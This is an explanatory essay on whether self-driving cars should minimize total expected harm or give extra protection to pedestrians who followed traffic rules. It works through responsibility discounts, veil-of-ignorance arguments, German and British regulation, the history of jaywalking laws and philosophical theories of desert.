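# Protecting People Who Followed the Rules Versus Minimizing Total Harm

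## The choice between least total harm and extra protection

Automated systems sometimes face a danger to people that they can reduce or redirect but not remove. The self-driving car is the standard example, because a car that can no longer stop in time may still be able to steer, and its direction determines who is put at risk. Its designers could have it minimize total harm, counting everyone equally. Or they could have it give extra protection to people who followed the rules and behaved as other road users expected, such as a pedestrian on a sidewalk, and accept somewhat more total harm.

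A car cannot stop in time to avoid three people who have crossed against the signal and are standing in its lane. If it stays in the lane, each of the three has a 0.5 probability of dying. If it swerves, it misses them but mounts the sidewalk, where the one person walking has a 0.6 probability of dying. The passengers are safe either way, and nobody risks a nonfatal injury.

The total expected harm of an action is the probability of harm times its severity, summed over everyone affected, with each person counted equally. If a death has a severity of 1, staying in lane results in 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 expected deaths and swerving results in 0.6, so a system that minimizes total expected harm swerves. It swerves even though the person on the sidewalk is a rule-follower, someone who complied with the rules in force, and the three people in the road are rule-breakers.

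A responsibility discount changes the sum. This is a number r from 0 to 1 by which a person's risk counts for less because they are responsible for the dangerous situation. Suppose the three are responsible, and multiply their risk by 1 − r. The two options come out equal when

1.5 × (1 − r) = 0.6,

which gives r = 0.6. With a smaller discount the car swerves, and with a larger one it stays in lane. The same number can take the form of an exchange rate, meaning how many rule-breakers' deaths a system treats as equal to the death of one rule-follower. With a discount r the rate is 1/(1 − r), so the choice flips at 2.5 to 1.

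### The case for least total harm

Goodall (2014), in *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes*, knew of no published research on how a highly automated car should crash, and made a proposal of his own. His example is a bus that veers into the car's lane on a two-lane bridge. The car can leave the bridge, hit the bus head-on, or try to squeeze past on the right, which works if the bus corrects its course and makes the crash worse if it does not. Goodall's software would score each path X by

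f(X) = Σ s(x) · P(x | X),

where x runs over the possible outcomes, s(x) is the severity of an outcome and P(x | X) its probability given that path. The probabilities are the hard part technically and s is the hard part morally. In the first phase of the scheme, which Goodall thought feasible with the technology of the day, cars would minimize "global damage" under public standards, preferring injury to death and property damage to injury, and protecting vulnerable road users foremost. Machine learning would come later, inside those limits.

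Goodall also saw the problem with this formula. If a car must hit one of two motorcyclists and only one wears a helmet, minimizing harm means hitting the helmeted rider, who is more likely to survive, so people who paid for safety become the targets. The example involves no broken traffic rule, but it is relevant here because it shows that the formula leaves out how people came to face their risks.

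Defenders of minimizing total harm think it is right to count everyone's death equally. Death is as great a loss to someone who crossed on red as to someone on the sidewalk, and equal concern for all four people seems to leave no room for giving three of them less weight. But equal concern doesn't necessarily require adding up harms. Some egalitarian philosophers hold that a rescuer who can send one lifeboat, either to five people or to one, should toss a coin. In *The Intensive Care Lifeboat*, a survey of the public about rationing in neonatal care, the overwhelming majority sent the boat to the five. Still, anyone who wants to add up risks across people needs a reason for doing so.

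The best-known argument for minimizing total harm uses the veil of ignorance, a device in which people choose a rule without knowing which position they will occupy. Suppose you will be one of the four people in the example, with an equal chance of being each. If cars stay in lane, your risk of death is 1.5/4, or 0.375. If they swerve, it is 0.6/4, or 0.15. *Crash Algorithms for Autonomous Cars* (Hübner and White, 2018) sets out the general form of this argument, which comes from the economist John Harsanyi. If you have a 1/N chance of landing in each of N positions, your expected utility is Σ (1/N · Uᵢ). This equals the group's average utility, so the rule that maximizes your expected utility also maximizes the average.

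Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller applied this reasoning to cars without requiring anyone to be altruistic. As Hübner and White reconstruct it, the argument begins with owners who each choose their own car's settings. Whatever the others choose, each owner does better with a car that puts its occupants first, so everyone ends up with one, and everyone is then worse off than if all cars minimized harm. Self-interested people should therefore want one mandatory setting, and since none of them can tell what position they will hold in a future accident, they should want the setting that minimizes harm. The person who later dies on the sidewalk cannot easily complain that the policy was against their interests. *Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles* illustrates the general point with a friend who advises a traveller to fly because flying is safer than going by boat, which is good advice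 even if the plane crashes.

The argument depends heavily on the assumption that each person has an equal chance of being in any of the positions. Mongin (2001), in *The Impartial Observer Theorem of Social Ethics*, separates two steps in it, one from impartiality to ignorance and another from ignorance to equal probabilities. He finds neither compelling and the second especially easy to attack. Real pedestrians know their own habits. Suppose someone's chance of occupying any one of the three places in the road is only a fraction q of their chance of being the person on the sidewalk. Staying in lane is safer for that person whenever 1.5q is less than 0.6, or q is below 0.4. People who seldom cross on red thus have a selfish reason to want a discount of 0.6 or more. Gogoll and Müller rely on people's actual self-interest, so they cannot simply tell these people to forget what they know. Harsanyi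 can, because in his version the ignorance is a moral requirement. But his argument then depends on that requirement, and a critic may ask why impartiality should require us to ignore what people did as well as who they are.

In any case, reasoning behind a veil of ignorance may not favor the smallest total harm. In seven experiments with 6,261 participants, Huang, Greene and Bazerman (2019), in *Veil-Of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good*, found that people who first reasoned behind a veil later made more utilitarian choices, including in a policy decision about autonomous vehicles. But participants behind the veil in a later study of principles for AI, *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, gave priority to the least advantaged, according to Dolan (2023) in *DeepMind scientists demonstrate the value of using the “veil of ignorance”*. In the sidewalk case, that priority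 could reverse the verdict. The greatest risk to any one person is 0.5 if the car stays in its lane and 0.6 if it swerves, so a rule that minimizes the worst individual risk keeps the car in its lane, regardless of the signal.

Hübner and White have a more basic objection, which is that the same argument would justify John Harris's survival lottery, and hardly anyone accepts that. In the lottery, a computer picks a healthy person at random to be killed whenever their organs could save two or more patients. This raises everyone's chance of living, so self-interested people behind the veil would favor it too. A defender can sensibly answer that the car is already going to hit somebody, whereas the surgeon would be attacking a person who was in no danger. But the person on the sidewalk was in no danger either, and the defender's distinction doesn't follow from self-interest behind the veil.

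### A tie-breaker, a weight or a constraint

People who favor extra protection can mean different things by it. As a tie-breaker, it decides only between options with equal total expected harm. As a weight, it discounts harm to rule-breakers by r, so enough rule-breakers can still outweigh one rule-follower. As a constraint, it forbids putting the rule-follower in serious danger, however many rule-breakers would be saved. The differences show when the individual risks stay as they were and the number of people in the road varies. The weight here is r = 0.8, so harm to five rule-breakers counts as much as the same harm to one rule-follower.

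| People in the road | Expected deaths: stay / swerve | Tie-breaker | Weight (r = 0.8) | Constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 / 0.6 | Stay | Stay | Stay |
| 3 | 1.5 / 0.6 | Swerve | Stay | Stay |
| 30 | 15 / 0.6 | Swerve | Swerve | Stay |

With one person in the road, both approaches keep the car in its lane because that is also the least harmful course. With three, the weighting reduces 1.5 expected deaths to 0.3, so the car still stays in lane. With 30, it reduces 15 to 3, and the car swerves. The car would stay in lane in that case only if the discount were above 0.96, which means counting one rule-follower as much as more than 25 rule-breakers.

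The tie-breaker never applies in the table, and it would hardly ever apply on the road, because two estimates built from noisy sensor readings will almost never be exactly equal. To have any effect, it needs a margin within which differences count as ties, and the wider the margin, the more total harm the tie-breaker can add.

In *The “good enough” ethical setting for self-driving cars*, Jenkins (2016) uses "legality-adjusted aggregate harm minimisation" to describe weighting harm according to whether people obeyed the law. His example is a driver who plays chicken with an automated car by driving towards it on the wrong side of the road. Jenkins doubts that the car's law-abiding passengers should share that danger equally, but adds that someone must then decide how much protection a person loses for an offence, and that slight speeding should presumably reduce it less than a game of chicken.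 The answer need not be a single number. Kauppinen's *Who Should Bear the Risk When Self-Driving Vehicles Crash?* treats extra protection more like a constraint, though one that other moral considerations can override.

A constraint differs from a weight with r set to 1. At r = 1 the deaths of rule-breakers count for nothing, so a car would run down all 30 to spare the person on the sidewalk a sprained ankle. A constraint leaves their lives at full value and only rules out one way of saving them. But a constraint is hard to apply when harm is uncertain. All driving puts people on sidewalks at some risk, and Goodall pointed out that a car under an absolute ban on harming humans might never leave the driveway. So a workable constraint needs a threshold of risk below which it does not apply. This threshold creates an abrupt change that a weight does not. If it is set at 0.1, the car may swerve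 to save 30 people when the sidewalk risk is 0.09 but not when it is 0.11.

### Small shifts of risk

Forced choices, in which every available action puts someone at serious risk, are rare. The Christian Science Monitor's *Should a self-driving car ever run people over on purpose?* opens with five jaywalkers and one law-abiding pedestrian, then quotes Goodall as saying he does not see many such scenarios in real traffic. The Moral Machine, the best-known public experiment on these choices, also presented dilemmas in which deaths were certain. Roff's *The folly of trolleys* (2018) instead describes a car's software as making a long series of decisions from incomplete observations, with each decision changing the odds of what happens next.

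Designers therefore mostly settle modest questions. Goodall (2016), in *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management*, lists where the car sits in its lane, how much room it leaves a pedestrian, whether that room depends on the pedestrian's behavior, and how closely the car follows the vehicle ahead. He considers even a small move around a jaywalker an ethical decision, because the driver takes on a little risk for someone to whom she owes no legal duty. He also describes a patent in which a car in the middle lane of a freeway, with a truck on its left and a small car on its right, moves slightly towards the small car, presumably because that collision would do less damage. This is unlikely to hurt anyone on any given day, but over millions of miles truck drivers have slightly fewer crashes and drivers of small cars slightly more, without having been asked.

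The sidewalk case has the same structure at this scale. If every probability is divided by a million, the choice is whether to pass three people at the curb with a little more room or a little less. A fleet that meets the situation a million times should still expect 1.5 deaths under one setting and 0.6 under the other, and the discount at which the better setting changes is still 0.6. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) frames the question this way, as who is put at what risk. The decision also comes much earlier than the crash. A car that slows down when people gather at a red signal may never have to choose between them and the sidewalk, though slowing down delays its passengers by a few seconds.

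Comparing risks raises two complications. First, Goodall suggests that the value placed on a life should rise more than proportionately as death becomes likely, just as people rescue trapped miners without first asking what it will cost. If a planner simply squared each probability, the sidewalk case would become 0.75 against 0.36, and the choice would flip at a discount of 0.52. The exchange rate inferred from a system's behavior therefore depends on how the system treats probability. Second, risk estimates depend on whose perspective is used. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) compares planners that minimize risk from different road users' points of view, and finds that the risk as others would see it generally differs from the risk calculated from the car's own position.

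### Swerving is a separate question

In the sidewalk case, the car only has to brake to protect the rule-follower. Someone who thinks it should stay in lane may care about the red signal, or may have a separate objection to turning a danger onto a person it did not threaten. Jenkins notes that a court might condemn a car for steering away from five people into one, since it would have aimed at the one. That worry remains even if all six were obeying every rule. Hübner and White want crash algorithms to respect the distinction between people involved in an impending crash and people who are not. One way they draw it uses the philosopher Philippa Foot's contrast between a right to be helped and a stronger right not to be interfered with, neither of which depends on the traffic signal.

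Swapping the two groups' positions separates protecting rule-followers from refusing to redirect a danger. The rule-follower is now in the car's lane, crossing on green, with a 0.6 probability of dying if the car goes straight. The three rule-breakers are in the next lane, where nobody may walk, and each has a 0.5 probability of dying if the car swerves. A system that minimizes total expected harm swerved in the original case but now stays in lane. One that never redirects a danger stays in lane both times. One that gives rule-followers strong protection stayed in lane before but now swerves into three people. That is much harder to accept, which suggests that much of the original intuition may have come from reluctance to swerve.

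Even this pair of cases does not fully isolate rule-following. A system that minimizes the worst individual risk also stays in lane in the first case and swerves in the second, because 0.5 is less than 0.6. Lowering the rule-follower's risk to 0.4 in the original case distinguishes that system from one that gives rule-followers extra protection. Minimizing the worst individual risk now means swerving onto the sidewalk, while a constraint, or any discount above about 0.73, still keeps the car in its lane.

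## Who counts as having followed the rules

The person on the sidewalk has obeyed the law, is where drivers expect pedestrians to be, and had no part in creating the danger. Any of these could be the reason for protecting that person, and since all three apply, designers don't need to choose between them. Other road users meet only one or two of these conditions, so designers who want a car to favor rule-followers have to decide which condition makes someone a rule-follower.

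### Lawful, expected and non-involved conduct

Conduct is lawful if it follows the rules in force where it occurs. Conduct is expected if other road users could reasonably anticipate it. A person is non-involved if they played no part in creating the risk that must now be divided.

Jaywalking, or crossing a road where or when the rules forbid it, is unlawful but often expected. Copenhagen and New York long had similar restrictions on crossing at signals, yet far more people ignored them in New York. A driver who knows that everyone on a certain street crosses in the middle of the block slows down there, but may still believe that pedestrians ought to keep out of the way. "Expected" can therefore mean what people will probably do or what others are entitled to demand of them. A car has to predict what people will do in order to brake in time. The principle of trust in traffic law, which lets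 road users assume that others will obey the rules, concerns what they are entitled to demand.

A wheelchair user finds the sidewalk blocked by scaffolding and goes around it in the road. Many American traffic codes forbid walking along a roadway only where there is a usable sidewalk, so this person may be following the rules even in a traffic lane. Under a code without that exception, they have broken the rules but done nothing blameworthy. Drivers have reason to expect them only if the scaffolding is visible, which it isn't to a driver coming around the corner. The wheelchair user's presence in the road is one cause of the danger, but the contractor who blocked the sidewalk is more plausibly the one who created it.

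A child who runs into the road after a ball usually breaks a rule too. Nobody expects that particular child, but a ball rolling out between parked cars is a familiar warning that a child may follow. The child helped create the danger by leaving the sidewalk. But it is hard to apply any idea of fault to children, and German civil law does not hold those under ten responsible for harm they accidentally cause in a collision with a motor vehicle.

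A passenger asleep in a driverless taxi has broken no rule and surprised nobody, but the taxi is on the road because she ordered it, and without her trip the pedestrian in front of it would be safe. It is hard to say how much this involves her in the pedestrian's danger. A bus passenger shares the trip with forty others, and a toddler in a car seat did not choose to travel. A delivery van may carry nobody, and then the customer caused the trip as much as the taxi passenger did, but is at home and in no danger from it.

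| Person | Lawful? | Expected? | Non-involved? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian on the sidewalk | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Jaywalker where everyone jaywalks | No | As a prediction | No |
| Wheelchair user passing a blocked sidewalk | Depends on the local code | If the obstruction is visible | Arguably |
| Child running after a ball | Usually not | Once the ball appears | No |
| Passenger in the car | Yes | Yes | No |

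In *Automated Driving Without Ethics*, Evans, de Moura and colleagues (2023) treat everyone affected by a maneuver as having a claim to safety and a moral expectation of how the car should balance that claim against others. Under their scheme, human experts decide during design which facts about a situation carry moral weight, such as whether someone is the car's passenger. The experts would need separate entries for having crossed on red and for having helped to create the danger, because a single entry would misclassify the passenger and the jaywalker.

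### How crossing the street became an offence

Lawfulness looks like the easiest of the three to program, because legislators have already written the rules down. But the rules about walking in the road are fairly recent, and the people who pushed for them were not neutral.

In the United States, the older legal rule gave everyone an equal right to the highway and required each user to take due care not to injure the others. A person standing in the middle of the street had a legal right to be there. "Jay" was slang for a greenhorn, and by 1909 Kansans were calling careless pedestrians jaywalkers. Kansas City banned diagonal crossing in 1911. In 1915, when New York's police commissioner wanted to apply the word "jaywalker" to anyone who crossed mid-block, the New York Times objected that it was "highly opprobrious".

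The first ordinances thus came before the car industry's campaign, but the campaign made them common. As road deaths rose after the First World War, much of the public blamed motorists, and in 1923 some 42,000 people in Cincinnati signed a petition for devices that would limit cars to 25 miles an hour. The historian Peter Norton describes how motor clubs, dealers and manufacturers tried to shift the blame. They ridiculed jaywalkers in public safety campaigns, and the manufacturers' trade association supplied newspapers with accident reports that faulted pedestrians. In 1925 Los Angeles adopted an ordinance that the car lobby had drafted, and other cities copied it.

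This history is evidence against seeing the rules as a bargain that drivers and pedestrians made on equal terms, but it does not show that the rules are bad. Faster traffic made it useful to keep people and cars apart, and a rule can save pedestrians' lives even if its sponsors mainly wanted clear roads. The rules also differ between countries. Singapore requires pedestrians who cross within 50 meters of a pedestrian crossing to use it. Great Britain has no general offence of jaywalking and leaves pedestrians to judge when it is safe to cross. French drivers must let a pedestrian who has started to cross continue, even if the pedestrian is ignoring the rules.

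Several American jurisdictions have relaxed their jaywalking laws to different degrees. Virginia still prohibits jaywalking, but since March 2021 police there have not been allowed to stop pedestrians for it. California also kept its rule, but under the Freedom to Walk Act, in force since January 2023, police may stop someone only when a reasonably careful person would see an "immediate danger of a collision". A New York City law that took effect in February 2025 goes further by allowing pedestrians to cross outside a crosswalk or against the signal, though anyone crossing outside a crosswalk must yield to traffic that has the right of way.

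A car that protects rule-followers would have to track these differences. Someone who crosses a street illegally in Richmond is a rule-breaker, even though the police will leave them alone. Someone who crosses the same way in Manhattan may be a rule-follower if they left approaching traffic enough room. New York has in effect replaced a rule about where to cross with a rule about yielding. A car can find the crosswalks on a map, but to determine whether a pedestrian yielded, it has to judge speeds and distances, including its own.

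Supporters of these reforms relied heavily on figures showing who received the tickets. In Ferguson, Missouri, the US Department of Justice found in 2015 that Black people were 67 percent of the population but 95 percent of those charged with "manner of walking in roadway". ProPublica and the Florida Times-Union reported in 2017 that Black residents of Jacksonville, 29 percent of the population, had received 55 percent of pedestrian tickets over five years. Mercedes Narcisse, who sponsored the New York law, noted that more than 90 percent of the city's jaywalking tickets in 2023 went to Black and Latino people, who are about half of its residents. These figures compare each group's share of tickets with its share of the population, not with how often its members crossed illegally, so they cannot show how much of the gap comes from police choices. But walking habits would have to differ enormously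 between groups to explain a gap as wide as Ferguson's.

### Judging conduct by the risk it creates

Critics can object that a protection tied to law would inherit the law's unfairness, but the ticket figures are weaker evidence for this than they seem. A police officer chooses whom to stop, while a car that detects a red signal can apply the same rule to everyone who crosses. Biased enforcement would affect the system only if its developers trained it on police records, for example to estimate who was at fault in past crashes.

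A more serious problem is that some districts have few crosswalks, so people there have to choose between a long detour and an offence. Suppose residents of one district make 5 percent of their crossings illegally, and residents of another, where crosswalks are much farther apart, make 50 percent illegally. With a responsibility discount of 0.6 on every illegal crossing, the average weight of a person crossing is 1 − 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.97 in the first district and 1 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7 in the second. The car therefore gives people in the second district less protection, even though it applies the same rule in both.

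One reply is to judge people by the risk their conduct created rather than by whether it was lawful. Crossing an empty street on red at night endangers nobody, whereas someone reading a phone can add to the danger by stepping out lawfully on green in front of a car that is plainly not stopping. Breaking the rule is also not a reliable sign of carelessness. Among pedestrians observed in Montreal and Quebec City, those holding a phone were less likely to cross on red, and illegal crossing was associated with watching the traffic. Marked crosswalks without signals are not always safer than unmarked ones, because pedestrians take more care at unmarked ones, where they do not count on drivers to stop. California's test for when police may intervene already takes roughly this approach, since it depends on the danger of a collision.

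The difficulty is in measuring the risk that someone created. The natural formula is

risk created = P(collision given what the person did) − P(collision given the alternative),

and everything then depends on the alternative. If the wheelchair user's alternative was to stay at home, they created the whole risk of going around the scaffolding. If it was the safest reasonable way of making the trip, they may have created none, because the road was the only way past. Someone must decide what it is reasonable to ask of a person who needs to get down the street, and that is the sort of judgment that traffic law was supposed to supply.

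A measure of the risk a person creates also penalizes people who walk slowly. Crossing a 12-meter road takes 8.6 seconds at 1.4 meters per second and 15 seconds at 0.8. An older person walking at the slower speed is in the road 75 percent longer than a younger person walking at the faster one, and so may create more risk by crossing at the same place and time. A designer could use a standard walking speed for everyone, but the result would no longer measure the risk each person actually created.

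### The German commission's rule on non-involved parties

Germany's first official guidance on automated driving treated non-involvement, rather than obedience to traffic law, as a reason to protect someone. The federal transport minister had asked for guidelines from the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), a panel of lawyers, philosophers, engineers and industry representatives led by former constitutional judge Udo Di Fabio. The ninth of its 20 rules, on unavoidable accidents, strictly prohibits any distinction based on personal features such as age, gender, and physical or mental constitution. It also forbids designers "to offset victims against one another", but allows that general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable". Under the same rule, anyone "involved in the generation of mobility risks" may not sacrifice "non-involved parties".

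The rule does not define "non-involved". If mobility risks are the risks of running vehicles, then passengers, operators and manufacturers are involved and pedestrians are not, even if they cross on red. All four pedestrians in the sidewalk case would then be non-involved, and the rule would provide no basis for choosing among them. But if stepping into the road also creates a mobility risk, the three in the road are involved. The rule then protects people who stayed out of the road, so the car may not sacrifice the one on the sidewalk to save the three.

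The wording fits the narrower meaning better. The rule applies to parties who might sacrifice others, and three people standing in front of a car are not sacrificing anyone. When the Commission discussed how far a car should protect its own occupants, it held that a driver or user has no general duty to die for others, because imposing one would be incompatible with human dignity. But it repeated that people involved in mobility risks may not sacrifice those who are not. The passenger who broke no rule therefore counts as involved, and the jaywalker probably doesn't.

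These two principles are hard to apply together. In one of the Commission's examples, a car on a hillside road detects several children playing ahead and can avoid them only by driving off a cliff. Under one principle, the occupant need not give up his life; under the other, the children must not be sacrificed if they are non-involved. One could reconcile the principles by using "sacrifice" only for steering a danger onto someone it did not already threaten, so that staying on the road would not count. But this brings back the distinction between redirecting a danger and leaving it on its course, and the car would still hit the children. The Commission used the example to ask whether a programmer should make this decision for the driver at all.

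Involvement can also mean already being in the path of the danger, whoever created it. Hübner and White's distinction between people involved in an impending crash and people outside it is closer to this meaning. The Commission also came closer to it when it considered a different approach for cases where several lives are "already imminently threatened" and the only aim is to save as many "innocent people" as possible. Requiring the course with the fewest deaths seemed reasonable to the Commission, but its members could not agree and asked for more study. They did not explain "innocent", the only word in the passage that might refer to how people had behaved. The Commission also uses the word when discussing the Federal Constitutional Court's 2006 judgment on the Aviation Security Act, which was about shooting down hijacked aircraft. The innocent people on such a plane are those who are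 not hijackers, and a pedestrian who crossed on red is hardly comparable to a hijacker.

The Commission thought that programming cars in advance to minimize the number of victims could be justified if it reduced the risk "to every single road user in equal measure". Its members compared this to compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people whom nobody can identify beforehand but is in everyone's interest. A policy of swerving onto sidewalks fails this condition, because people who seldom cross on red gain less from it than others do. A fleet that avoids enough crashes overall might still meet a weaker condition, that everyone should be safer than they were with human drivers.

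### Whether conduct is a personal feature

The Commission's examples of personal features are all lasting facts about who somebody is, whereas crossing on red is something a person does, and most people could have done otherwise. On an ordinary reading, then, the ban lets designers take conduct into account. It would still cover a person's record. Police in China have tested facial recognition to identify jaywalkers, and one such system led to the public shaming of a businesswoman after it picked up her face from an advertisement on a passing bus. A car can respond to where pedestrians are standing without any other information about them, but looking up their past offences would be sorting people.

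Conduct can be hard to separate from personal features in practice. Someone with dementia may walk into traffic because of the illness, and a child may run after a ball because of their age. If the car gave less protection to people who enter the road unlawfully, it would indirectly protect both of them less because of their age or mental constitution. Designers could exempt anyone who cannot be blamed, but the car would then have to recognize children and people with dementia, which is itself a distinction based on personal features.

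German legislators did not resolve the matter. The 2021 act on autonomous driving, which allowed driverless vehicles to operate in approved areas, requires an accident-avoidance system designed to avoid and reduce harm, with human life as the highest priority. When every alternative endangers human life, the system must provide for "keine weitere Gewichtung anhand persönlicher Merkmale" (no further weighting based on personal characteristics). The government's explanatory memorandum, in the Deutscher Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021), repeats the Commission's examples of such characteristics and introduces them with "etwa" ("for instance"), so the list is open.

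Kriebitz, Max and Lütge (2022), in *The German Act on Autonomous Driving*, apply this provision to a car that must hit either a jaywalker or a person obeying the law. They find nothing in the act that settles whether the car may hit the jaywalker because of the jaywalking, and they call it "questionable" whether obedience to the law is a characteristic comparable to ethnicity or age. Lütge had sat on the Ethics Commission, so its members evidently did not all regard the gap as closed. They want public authorities to fill the gap, because companies lack the moral legitimacy to do so.

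A lawyer could argue either way about whether the ban covers conduct. The memorandum's examples all concern who a person is, which suggests that the ban does not. But the memorandum also requires any rule for dilemmas to conform to the constitutional guarantees of human dignity and the right to life, and both apply fully to people who cross on red. A court that started from those guarantees might reject a rule that gives people less weight because of their conduct, without having to call conduct a personal characteristic.

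The act contains neither the Commission's sentence about non-involved parties nor its ban on offsetting victims. The word "unbeteiligt" (uninvolved) does appear in another provision of the bill, under which the vehicle must refuse a human supervisor's remote order for a maneuver that would endanger "am Verkehr teilnehmende oder unbeteiligte Personen" (people taking part in traffic or uninvolved people). Here "uninvolved" means outside traffic, regardless of whether the person helped create the risk, and both groups get the same protection. German traffic rules address pedestrians as well as drivers, so the person on the sidewalk may well count as taking part in traffic. Someone sitting in their front garden would be a clearer example of an uninvolved person.

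A German decree of 2022 forbids a car to rank the safety of other road users and uninvolved third parties below that of its occupants when it can protect the occupants' lives only by endangering people outside. The rule responds to a Mercedes representative's announcement that the company's cars would put their occupants first. It stops the car from giving the passenger extra protection, but does not require the car to give her less because her trip created the danger.

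In compensation law, by contrast, Germany has long taken the conduct of injured people into account. Under its *Road Traffic Act*, the holder of a vehicle must compensate people injured by its operation, except in cases of force majeure, and the injured don't have to prove fault. Their own fault can reduce the payment, however. If a court holds a pedestrian 60 percent responsible, the pedestrian recovers 40 percent of the loss, just as a responsibility discount of 0.6 leaves 40 percent of their risk. Under the act, nobody may exclude or limit a paying passenger's claim against the holder. For this purpose, the passenger is a potential victim of the trip and the holder is responsible for its risk.

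This resemblance is a poor argument for discounting risk on the road. A court decides about money after a hearing, with time to find out why someone was in the roadway, and an appeal can correct its mistakes. A car would apply the discount in a fraction of a second to a person's chance of survival. One can consistently hold that a careless pedestrian should receive less compensation and that the car should have done just as much to avoid hitting them.

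### European and British guidance

In *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles*, an expert group's report to the European Commission, Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues (2020) approach dilemmas through the distribution of risk in ordinary driving. They hold that a car's behavior in an unavoidable crash can be ethical if it follows from a continuous distribution of risk that aims to improve road safety and equality between categories of road users. They would also let cars behave differently around pedestrians and cyclists, so that these groups become as well protected as others without having to adapt to the new vehicles. These categories are based on how people travel, so a cyclist who has run a red light is still a cyclist, and the reason for extra care, that cyclists have no steel shell, still applies.

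In Great Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to prepare a statement of safety principles, which ministers must consider when deciding whether a vehicle can drive itself safely and legally. Under the act, the principles should aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and for their use to make British roads safer than they would otherwise be. The UK government's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation paper published in June, contains a draft statement with ten principles. The consultation closed on 9 September 2026, according to *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, a briefing by the law firm CMS.

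None of the ten principles makes a person's protection depend on that person's conduct. The first applies to the self-driving vehicle, which must use the road "in accordance with traffic laws and the Highway Code". Since 2022, the Highway Code itself has placed the greatest responsibility for taking care on those whose vehicles can do the most harm. The fifth principle, on expectations, also applies to the vehicle, which must be predictable. Other people's obedience matters only in the tenth, on comparisons with human drivers, under which the drivers used as a benchmark should "follow traffic rules" and be unimpaired and undistracted.

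The sixth principle comes closest to a rule for dividing risk. Vehicles should seek to minimize risk to the people inside and outside them, without "any disproportionate increase in risk" to one group, and when a safety risk occurs they should "seek to minimise the potential for harm". The last clause supports counting everyone equally, which in the sidewalk case points towards swerving. The clause about groups could point the other way if swerving cars made sidewalks noticeably more dangerous for the people on them. The UK government gives cyclists and pedestrians as examples of groups, and all four people in the sidewalk case are pedestrians. If pedestrians who cross on red, most of whom break no law in Britain, were a separate group, giving their safety less weight would be the kind of increase in risk that the principle tells vehicles to avoid.

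## Desert: whether rule-breakers deserve less protection

One argument for keeping the car in its lane is that the three people in the road deserve less protection because they did something wrong and the person on the sidewalk did not. Desert is what a person ought to get, good or bad, because of what they did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desert* contrasts it with entitlement, which depends on an institution's rules. A cruel grandson who inherits under a valid will is entitled to the fortune but doesn't deserve it. An athlete who has trained for years deserves a chance to compete, even if no rule obliges anyone to hold the event. Similarly, a green signal entitles pedestrians to cross regardless of their character, so an argument from desert cannot rest on the traffic code alone. Desert also differs from liability to harm, which people can incur without deserving anything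 bad.

The argument runs as follows:

1. The rule-breaker did wrong.
2. Doing wrong lowers what a person deserves.
3. A harm is less bad when it falls on someone who deserves less.
4. So the system should give less weight to harm that falls on the rule-breaker.

The conclusion also depends on an unstated assumption, that a car or its maker may act on what people deserve.

### How desert enters a calculation of outcomes

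In *Adjusting utility for justice*, Feldman (1997) tries to answer the complaint that utilitarians ignore justice. He imagines cruel Haves, who have always lived well on what they stole, and decent Have Nots, who have suffered all their lives. Someone can give extra goods to either group, and the goods will produce the same amount of pleasure either way. A utilitarian who only adds up pleasure has little reason to prefer the Have Nots. Feldman proposes adjusting the value of each pleasure and pain according to what the recipient deserves.

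Arrhenius's *Desert as Fit* lists the principles behind this adjustment: pain is less bad when it falls on someone with negative desert, meaning someone who deserves some pain, and worse when it falls on someone with positive desert. It is harsh to say that a person who crossed on red deserves pain, but positive desert can be a reason to favor the rule-follower even without that claim. If the person on the sidewalk deserves more happiness than the people in the road, harm to that person is worse, even if nobody in the road deserves to suffer.

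Arrhenius, following the philosopher Ingmar Persson, finds two ideas in Feldman's work. The merit idea is that a person's well-being counts for more the more they deserve. The fit idea is that what matters is how close people come to getting what they deserve. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a simple formula for each, where w is a person's well-being and d is the well-being they deserve. Each person adds w × d to the value of the outcome under the merit formula, and w − |d − w| under the fit formula.

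Suppose everyone in the sidewalk case would lose 100 units of future well-being by dying. The person on the sidewalk deserves 100, and crossing on red has reduced what each of the others deserves from 100 to 95. Under the merit formula, the rule-follower's death counts as a harm of 10,000 and a rule-breaker's as 9,500. Under the fit formula, the figures are 200 and 190. Both formulas produce a responsibility discount of 0.05, so the car swerves. The choice flips at a discount of 0.6, which would require one careless crossing to reduce what a person deserves from 100 to 40.

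The formulas give different results if everyone has only 80 units ahead of them. The merit discount remains 0.05, but the fit formula assigns each death a badness of 160, so its discount disappears. The rule-breakers already have less than they deserve, and losing more is as bad for them as for anyone else.

### Fault forfeits first

Kagan's version of the argument does not assume that the guilty deserve to suffer. His 2005 lecture *The Geometry of Desert* describes an explosion that has left two factory workers, Amos and Boris, in equal pain, with only one dose of painkiller available. If neither man was at fault, a coin toss seems right. But if Boris negligently left a sparking mechanism on, most people would give the dose to Amos. Kagan calls the principle that those at fault should be helped last "fault forfeits first", a phrase he takes from Joel Feinberg.

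Boris is still in line for a dose, however, and should get one if there are two. Retributivists, who think that people who are vicious enough deserve to suffer, might deny the second dose to someone who had caused the explosion on purpose. Moderates think nobody deserves to suffer, however vicious, but they can still put Amos first. A moderate would likewise want the car to do everything it could to protect three people crossing on red, as long as this put nobody else in danger.

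Kagan turns the principle into a discount on the well-being of people at fault, which works the same way as r. The discount might be 20 percent for someone slightly culpable and 70 percent for someone highly vicious. In the sidewalk case, a 20 percent discount makes the 1.5 expected deaths in the road count as 1.2, twice the 0.6 on the sidewalk, so the car swerves. A 70 percent discount makes them count as 0.45, so the car stays in its lane. Kagan chose these percentages only as illustrations, but if they are roughly right, desert keeps the car in its lane only if crossing on red is much closer to serious vice than to a slight fault.

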